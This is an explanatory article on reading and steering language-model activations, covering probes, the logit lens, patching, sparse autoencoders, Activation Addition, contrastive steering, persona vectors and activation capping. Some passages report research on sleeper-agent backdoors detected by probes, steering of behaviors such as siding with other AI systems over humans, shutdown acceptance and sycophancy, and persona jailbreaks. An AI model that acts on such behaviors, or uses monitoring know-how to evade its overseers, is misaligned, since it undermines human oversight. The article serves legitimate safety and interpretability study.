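# Activation Addition, Patchscopes, LatentQA and Activation Oracles: Reading and Steering the Activations of Language Models

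## What are activations, and how can they be read or changed?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. These lists contain whatever the model has computed about a passage so far, including much that never appears in its output, but nobody can tell what an activation holds by looking at the numbers. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups built methods that put an activation, or a vector made from activations, back into a running language model. One of these methods changes what the model writes, and the others produce text meant to describe what the activation encodes.

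This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside a neural network rather than only its inputs and outputs. One motive is safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

### From a sentence to an activation

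*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" to explain language models to non-experts. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum"), but here we treat each word as one token, which gives five tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that it learned in training. The five embeddings then go through a stack of layers.

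A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "Tower" can pick up the fact that "Eiffel" came before it. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, and often seems to be where the model retrieves facts. Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

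Here h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. This vector is the sum of the embedding and everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that all layers read from and add to. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

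An activation, as the term is used here, is the state of the residual stream at one layer for one token, though researchers also use the word for other intermediate values in a network. It is a list of numbers whose length depends on the model. Each activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL (2019) and 4,096 in Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Gaperon has 32 layers, so five tokens produce 160 activations, or about 655,000 numbers. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, unlike its weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt.

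Attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activation at "Tower" cannot depend on "is in", and only the last token has access to the whole prompt. A vector can take in this context within the first few layers. In *Patchscopes*, a post on Google Research's blog, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) started from the text "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…". They took the activation at "It" after four layers and placed it in a different prompt, one built to make the model repeat a word. The model wrote "Patchscopes", so the activation at "It" already contained the name from the previous sentence. An activation can therefore contain a fair part of the preceding text as well as what the model has computed from it, and separating the two is one of the hard problems in reading activations.

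After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns each token's final vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The final vector at "in" gives "Paris" the highest score. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again. One complete run from tokens to scores is called a forward pass.

### Directions and norms

A vector has a length and a direction, like an arrow. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Doubling the vector to (6, 8) doubles its norm and keeps its direction the same. When someone puts a vector into a model, its direction determines which way the computation shifts, and its norm, compared with the norm of the activation that was there before, determines how far.

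A single number in an activation doesn't necessarily mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream's whole space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept, such as refusal to answer or the topic of weddings, corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of activations. If so, the projection φ·h, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and sums the products, approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation h. Adding a multiple of φ to h should also push the model's output toward the concept. Researchers often find a candidate direction by subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

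Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Probes and steering experiments support the weak version, that some concepts have directions. The evidence against the strong version, that all concepts have directions, includes algorithms inside models that depend on nonlinear transformations and features that spread over several interacting subspaces. Many researchers also suspect that models encode far more concepts than an activation has numbers, an idea known as superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so the remaining concepts would have to overlap slightly with others. Pushing an activation along one direction would then also move it slightly along the directions that overlap with it.

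### Four older tools

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation. For a yes-or-no property, it consists of one direction and a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and coauthors probed a sleeper agent, which is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023. They took scripted exchanges in which the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the averages. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones with an AUC above 0.99. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They built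 the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. However, MacDiarmid and coauthors argued that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the high score is limited evidence of what this direction means.

The **logit lens**, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle-layer activation, as though the model ended there, and produces a ranking of tokens. In Lincroft and colleagues' readout for the Eiffel Tower example, taken at "Tower" after layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), such readouts have exposed facts that a model was explicitly told not to reveal. But middle-layer activations may have a different format from those at the end, and *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues,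 2024), the paper behind the blog post, notes that accuracy falls substantially in early layers. A token that ranks highly in a middle layer also isn't always the one the model outputs. At a workshop that Lincroft's group ran, a student tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" on Llama-3.1-8B. Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

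In **activation patching**, researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. The basic experiment uses two prompts and three forward passes. The first pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the model predicts "Paris", and stores the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", for which it predicts "Rome". The third runs the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the prediction becomes "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to carry the difference between the prompts. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. In practice, researchers repeat this across layers, tokens and many prompt pairs, and record how much the scores change as well as whether the answer changes.

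A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, breaks activations into parts without anyone having to name the parts beforehand. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list of coefficients z, and a decoder D, which rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. The usual training objective is to minimize

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the error of the rebuilt activation and the right-hand term penalizes large coefficients, so that only a few are active for any one activation. Researchers call the learned directions features. Many features respond to one recognizable theme, but a person or another model still has to look through the texts that activate a feature most and work out a label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations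 of LLM Activations*, also warn of unpredictable gaps in what the features cover.

### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

Probes, the logit lens and SAE readouts give correlational evidence by showing that a property can be read from an activation. Patching and steering (adding a vector to the activation to change the output) give causal evidence, because changing the activation changes the model's behavior. It takes more work to establish whether the model relies on the property when nobody intervenes.

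Being able to read a property from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. An activation can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also score well by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. And a powerful enough reading method may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activation. One standard check, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it is nearly as accurate on those as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the activation. Barez and colleagues cite a more alarming result from Sutter and coauthors in 2025, that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to any chosen algorithm.

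This worry applies to methods that turn activations into prose, because a language model is a far more powerful reader than a linear probe and can draw on its own knowledge. It may give a correct answer about Paris because the activation holds "Paris", or because the activation holds "Eiffel Tower" and the model supplies the city. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term privileged information for what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Fluent, accurate text about an activation is not enough to show that the text contains privileged information.

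Causal evidence has a different limitation, because a large added vector can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself, shift several features at once, or produce the behavior through a pathway the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. Patching looks somewhat safer because the model did compute the inserted activation, though for another prompt.

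To get closer to ordinary use, researchers can take the property away. In amnesic probing, a technique from 2021, they find the direction w of a probe and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then let the forward pass continue with h′. If performance drops on a task that should need the property, the model was probably relying on it. But the subtraction may also damage other information that shares the direction, which would exaggerate the effect. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still use the property, because models often store the same information in more than one place.

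### The methods in outline

The newer methods use injection, which means adding a vector to an activation during a forward pass or replacing the activation with that vector. The target model is the model under study. The verbalizer is the model that receives an activation and produces text about it, and it may be a copy of the target.

Activation Addition, introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), needs no verbalizer because its purpose is to change the target's own output. Patchscopes typically uses an existing model without further training. LatentQA (Pan and coauthors, 2024) and its successors fine-tune the verbalizer, which means training an existing model further on new examples. This takes little computing with LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights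 unchanged. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbalizer for a model with 8 billion weights in only 10 hours of computing on an H100, a data-center graphics processor.

| Method | Year | Vector injected | Receiving model | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | 2023 | The difference between the activations of two prompts, scaled and added | The target model | Text with a shifted topic or tone | None |
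| Patchscopes | 2024 | One activation, in place of another in a second prompt | Usually the target model, sometimes a larger one | A continuation of the second prompt that reflects the activation | None within one model; a learned mapping between different model families |
| LatentQA | 2024 | The activations of many tokens at one layer | A fine-tuned verbalizer, usually a copy of the target | Answers to questions | Yes, on questions with known answers |
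| Activation Oracles | 2025 | One or more activations, added at placeholder tokens | A copy of the target with LoRA adapters | Answers to questions | Yes, on about 1 million examples of several kinds |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | One activation, in place of a token's embedding | A fine-tuned copy of the target | A description, from which another model rebuilds the activation | Yes, first on text summaries, then by reinforcement learning to improve the rebuilt activation |

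## How does adding a vector steer a model?

Before Activation Addition, researchers could steer language models by adding vectors, but they had to search for each vector. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for a vector that would make the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights and 12 layers, write a particular sentence. They started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it in small steps that made the sentence more probable. When they added the resulting vector at layer 6 or 7, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly.

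They also used arithmetic on these vectors to change a sentence's sentiment. They averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative worked less well. At 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste, and only at 2 did the model write "the taste is unpleasant."

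Turner and colleagues removed the need to search for a steering vector by computing it directly from the model's activations on two short prompts. Their method requires only forward passes, without training or labeled examples.

### Activation Addition step by step

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property you want to change, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
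3. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter layer ℓ, one for each token.
4. Subtract the second set from the first, token by token, and multiply the result by a coefficient c.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt. When the computation reaches layer ℓ, add the scaled differences to the activations of the first tokens, then let the forward pass continue.

For the token at position i, the last two steps amount to

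h(i) ← h(i) + c · (h⁺(i) − h⁻(i))

where h is the activation for the user's prompt, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the model computed (2, 1, 1) for "Love" and (−1, 1, 5) for "Hate". The difference is (3, 0, −4), which has norm 5. The middle number is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. With c = 2, the steering vector is (6, 0, −8). The user's prompt is "I hate you because", and the activation at "I" is (2, 6, 3), with norm 7. Adding the steering vector changes it to (8, 6, −5). The activations at "hate", "you" and "because" don't change at this layer. In later layers, attention at those tokens, and at every token the model generates, uses the altered activation at "I".

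Turner and colleagues ran this prompt on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the Love − Hate vector added, the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Subtracting the second prompt's activations matters. In one trial, the researchers added the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate", and the model kept insulting the user. The activations for "Love" presumably contain a lot that has little to do with love, such as that it is a single word at the start of a text, and the subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common. It is therefore rather surprising that subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" made the model start talking about weddings, since both prompts mention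 them.

Most of the steering effect comes from what the model's layers compute from a word, so the method does more than add that word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues tested this with the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", which makes GPT-2-XL abusive when they add it at layer 20. When they replaced it with the difference between the two words' embeddings, which no layer has processed, the new vector had almost no effect. Activations from just before layer 2 made the output noticeably angrier, though less so than the usual vector.

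### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

The user has to pick both the layer ℓ and the coefficient c, which Turner and colleagues did by trying combinations. Coefficients between 3 and 15 were typical. The Love vector worked best at layer 6 and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23, a difference they attribute to conspiracy theories being a more abstract concept. Once they had found good settings for one model and one kind of property, they could usually reuse them.

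Steering tends to work best at middle layers, because in early layers the model has not yet computed much about the concept, and in late layers little computation is left for the vector to influence. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a newer model. It uses layer 40 because a probe is about equally accurate at the layers around it, and half of the network comes after it.

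The coefficient determines how long the steering vector is relative to the activation it is added to. In the invented example, c = 10 would give a steering vector of (30, 0, −40), about seven times as long as the activation at "I". The sum, (32, 6, −37), has almost the same direction as the steering vector. Since a layer rescales the activations before reading them, little of the original information survives at that token. Real interventions can be this large. The Anger − Calm vector needed a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, and Turner and colleagues estimate that it determined around 90% of what later layers read there. The model probably stays coherent partly because the vector is added only at the first few tokens, which leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Random vectors of the same size changed GPT-2-XL's output but left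 it about as coherent as before, so the model is also fairly robust to noise.

However, too large a coefficient makes the output incoherent. With a coefficient of 100, the weddings pair produced fragments such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". Adding the vector later in the prompt steers the model more strongly, but adding it at the last token reliably breaks the output's syntax, perhaps because the model has no later tokens in which to combine the vector with the prompt.

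### How well Activation Addition works

The first version of the paper, which appeared in 2023 as *Activation Addition*, tested GPT-2-XL almost exclusively. Its clearest result concerns topic. *Activation Addition* contrasted "weddings" with a blank prompt, with c = 1, and sampled 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer. At layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations contained at least one of nine wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. This measure is lenient because one "bride" in 40 tokens counts as a success.

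Activation Addition also tested how the wedding vector changed the model's predictions of existing web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The vector reduced perplexity by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by 0.6% on the others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text instead raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13%. The vector also raised the probability of "bride" about fivefold on average. The tokens that lost the most probability had no theme in common, and their losses were much smaller.

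Turner and colleagues tested for side effects with 29,774 fill-in sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. In one, the model has to fill in what a salad spinner is used to remove (water). The wedding vector barely changed how often the right answer appeared among the model's top guesses. This is reassuring for one mild vector and one-word answers, but we can infer little from it about longer reasoning, which GPT-2-XL is too weak to do anyway.

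The October 2024 version, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, adds benchmark tests on two larger Meta models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B, both steered with the Love − Hate vector. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the vector reduced toxicity by 17% in OPT and by 5% in Llama-3. On movie reviews, it made Llama-3 continue negative openings positively 25 percentage points more often. The steered reviews lost more fluency and relevance to the prompt than the text in the toxicity test did. Some of that loss is unavoidable because a positive continuation doesn't fit a negative opening very well.

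Some vectors failed. They couldn't make GPT-2-XL follow a rule, such as saying a special phrase after the word "goose", and the model produced gibberish instead. The pair "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" partly worked on GPT-2-XL, which wrote that people flock to the Vatican to see the tower. The same pair had no such effect on Llama-1-13B, and the anger vector also failed there. Switching models may therefore require searching for new pairs.

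### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts contains everything that distinguishes those two prompts, including accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky et al., after the first author's name in the 2024 conference version.) Their method, usually shortened to CAA, starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behavior and one showing its opposite. Each pair consists of the same question with the letter A or B at the end. The researchers record the activation at the letter and compute

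v = (1/N) · Σ [h(question, answer showing the behavior) − h(question, other answer)]

where the sum runs over N questions. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so people call the result a difference-of-means vector.

Each difference can be written as s + e, where s is the behavior's contribution, which is the same in every pair, and e is whatever else separates that particular pair. Averaging keeps s in full. If the e's are independent and point in no consistent direction, averaging over N pairs shrinks them by a factor of about √N. CAA used between 290 and 1,000 questions for each behavior, which would make the leftover noise roughly 17 to 32 times smaller than in a single pair. Subtraction also helps because two responses to the same prompt share most of their content, which cancels (*SYNC*, 2026). Averaging cannot remove other differences that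 consistently accompany the behavior. If the answers that show the behavior are always longer, or are nearly always labeled A, then length or the letter ends up in the vector too.

CAA also adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, so it steers the whole response. Small multipliers are enough, mostly 1 or 2 in either direction. Larger ones degraded the text, according to both human readers and GPT-4. To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried all of them and measured the effect on 50 questions they hadn't used to compute the vector. Layer 13 worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and worked better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the information by then.

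They tested seven behaviors. Corrigibility means willingness to accept correction or changes from people, myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. AI coordination means siding with other AI systems over humans. The name "survival instinct" is misleading because a model scores higher if it accepts being switched off, and the table's label reflects this. Each cell shows results for multipliers of −1, 0 and +1. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, and the free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 10.

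| Behavior | Multiple choice, Llama 2 13B Chat | Free text, Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
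| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Most behaviors shift in the intended direction, and corrigibility and myopic reward shift a lot. But for some of the others, the two tests give different results. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowers sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions but raises it in free text. The refusal vector works on multiple choice but has no measurable effect in free text at these multipliers. The models differ in size, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be unwise to infer from multiple-choice results alone that a vector will change what a model writes.

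Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA does little harm to general capabilities. They tested the 13B model on two-option versions of questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding the vectors left this between 0.59 and 0.65. Subtracting them gave lower probabilities in most cases, down to 0.57 for the hallucination vector, which someone might subtract to make the model more accurate. Guessing would give 0.5, so subtracting that vector removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

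### Persona vectors

CAA needs a dataset of questions for every behavior. In 2025, Chen and coauthors introduced persona vectors, which need only the name and a short description of a character trait. From these, a language model writes pairs of opposing instructions for the trait, questions likely to bring it out, and a scoring guide. For example, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which applies the method to styles of reasoning, pairs "Respond like a strategic planner." with "Do not plan or outline." The target model then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards answers that don't follow their instruction. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of the remaining answers that show the trait, minus the average for the remaining answers that don't. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to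 its activations at each step as it writes.

The vector therefore comes from long text that the target model wrote itself, rather than from a single answer letter. Which model writes the instructions doesn't seem to matter much. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several, including small open ones, and got vectors that worked well with each. But the target must be able to produce the trait on request. Base models haven't been trained to follow instructions, so they need a workaround. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and has the model continue a story about what Alex would do.

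Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the recipe to 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, before and after steering. They call a trait natural if it scored at least 70 before steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and an intractable trait started low and stayed low, or yielded no usable vector. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most. Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. The natural category is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points, so natural traits may still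 have a direction in the model.

The most instructive failure was "evil", because gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character and so produced no positive examples to average. When Zeng and colleagues took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original, the original behaved in an evil way, and the remaining refusals appeared in its written reasoning. The original model therefore had the direction, but the standard recipe missed it because it only works if the model plays the character.

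The choice of tokens to average over is less settled. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and changed only where the activations came from, across three models and four kinds of task. The best vectors came from tokens where the model was about to produce or continue the behavior, and text that merely contained the behavior was a less reliable source. Researchers can also screen vectors with little compute before using them, by measuring how cleanly the two sets of activations separate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that cleaner separation predicts better steering, even after allowing for differences between layers and datasets.

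*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds the contrast automatically from families of related words in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It can steer toward or away from a single sense of a word. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) needs no contrasting examples at the time of steering. Instead, a second network, trained on thousands of steering requests, turns a plain-language request into a vector. It also works for requests that were not in its training data.

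### What people use the vectors for

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two uses for persona vectors besides changing a chatbot's tone. Developers can project a model's activations onto the vector to monitor whether the model is drifting toward a trait. They can also add the vector while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise instill the trait. The vector already supplies the shift toward the trait, so training builds less of it into the weights.

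*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses trait vectors to help shape the reward in the next stage of training. For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4 writes five pairs of instructions and a scoring guide, and the vector is computed from 2,400 responses by the model in training. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses language vectors to generate training text in languages that have little of it. The vector for a language is the average activation for that language minus the average for ten others.

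Vectors made for one purpose sometimes work for another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy. In Gemma, Google's open model, they reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-built CAA vector did, and in Qwen, 98% as much. The coefficients still needed tuning for the task.

The most developed safety application so far comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 responses per role from each of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They subtracted the average activation over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant persona. This vector, the Assistant Axis, measures how far a model is from its usual character. Steering away from the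 assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When the steered Qwen was asked to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Models could also drift away from the assistant end in long conversations without any steering. They drifted when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, but stayed close when the topic was coding.

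A constant push toward the assistant end would affect every response, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a conditional version, activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to norm 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. They set τ at the 25th percentile of their recorded projections, which is about where an average assistant response falls, and applied the formula at eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama.

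Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model behave harmfully. The ones they used gave the model a harmful persona, and without capping they succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the reported reduction is probably somewhat overstated.

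The floor also depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English in Qwen3-32B do not transfer to other languages. If normal responses in another language sit lower on the axis than they do in English, a floor set on English data will push them up unnecessarily.

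## What does successful steering prove about a representation?

Suppose a researcher builds a vector from honest and dishonest answers and adds it to a model's activations, and the model starts to answer more honestly. People draw several conclusions from results like this, and some go well beyond what the experiment shows.

| Claim about the vector v | What successful steering contributes | What else the claim needs |
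|---|---|---|
| Adding v can change the behavior | Direct evidence, for the prompts tested | Random vectors of equal norm, held-out prompts, results for single inputs, checks on unrelated behavior |
| The model represents honesty along v | Some evidence | Projections onto v that follow honesty in new text, without any intervention |
| The model normally uses v when it answers honestly | Weak evidence | Removal of v, and checks that the effect doesn't come from an unusual route |
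| v is the only or best direction for honesty | None | Comparison with vectors made in other ways |

Steering with a vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, and removing its direction from the activations tests whether it is necessary. Neither test establishes how the model normally produces the behavior, because steering can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and models often have backup mechanisms that can produce the behavior when the direction is removed.

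### Does the vector reliably change the behavior?

Almost any large change to a model's activations changes its output, so researchers need to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same norm. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared each CAA vector, which averages over many pairs of answers, with five random vectors, and varied how the model had to give its answer. Relative to the random vectors, the CAA vectors had a large standardized effect with the original answer format (4.94) and with direct answers (5.49), but an average effect of about zero when the researchers reversed the format, presumably by swapping the letters of the two answers. Such a swap would reverse the effect of a vector that carried only the letter and preserve the effect of one that carried only the behavior, so the near-zero average suggests a mixture of the two. Comparison with random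 vectors would not have revealed this without the reversed format.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on single inputs as well as on average. They computed CAA vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on held-out questions. For each question, they added the vector with seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and recorded the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior minus its score for the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. If the difference rises steadily from −2 at a multiplier of −1 to 4 at a multiplier of 1, the slope is 3. A negative slope means that the vector steers the model away from the behavior.

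Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behavior, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. An average can hide this. If 55 of 100 questions move by +2 and the other 45 by −1, the average is +0.65 and the vector appears to work.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter stood for the behavior, so the vectors should not have contained a preference for A or B. Despite this balancing, the models were easier to steer when the desired answer was B in a dataset on corrigibility and when it was A in one on self-awareness. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

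They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets as it had with the original prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, though its effect was smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is inconvenient because people usually want steering to make a model do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

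Using other kinds of prompts to compute the vectors doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested several, and with each, steering moved the answers to between 29% and 43% of test questions the wrong way. It also found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences have high cosine similarity before they are averaged, so low similarity is a useful warning sign. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Braun's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which covers 36 datasets, adds that steering works better when examples with and without the behavior separate cleanly along the vector. Braun suggests that vectors fail when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

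*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviors, between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering. This is compatible with Braun's finding and the similar result from Bhattarai and Alhanai, because a large difference between two groups' averages doesn't mean the groups separate cleanly. Two groups whose averages lie 10 apart still overlap a lot if each has a spread of 20, while averages only 2 apart are easy to separate if the spread is 0.5.

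### Does a direction that steers also represent the concept?

If a model represents a concept along a direction, projecting activations onto that direction should show which passages contain the concept, including passages not used to find it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering for 500 concepts in the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The test examples included difficult cases in which a related word appears in another sense.

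To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and report the scores on the other half. These are the averages over both models and two layers in each:

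| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen for accurate detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
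| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |

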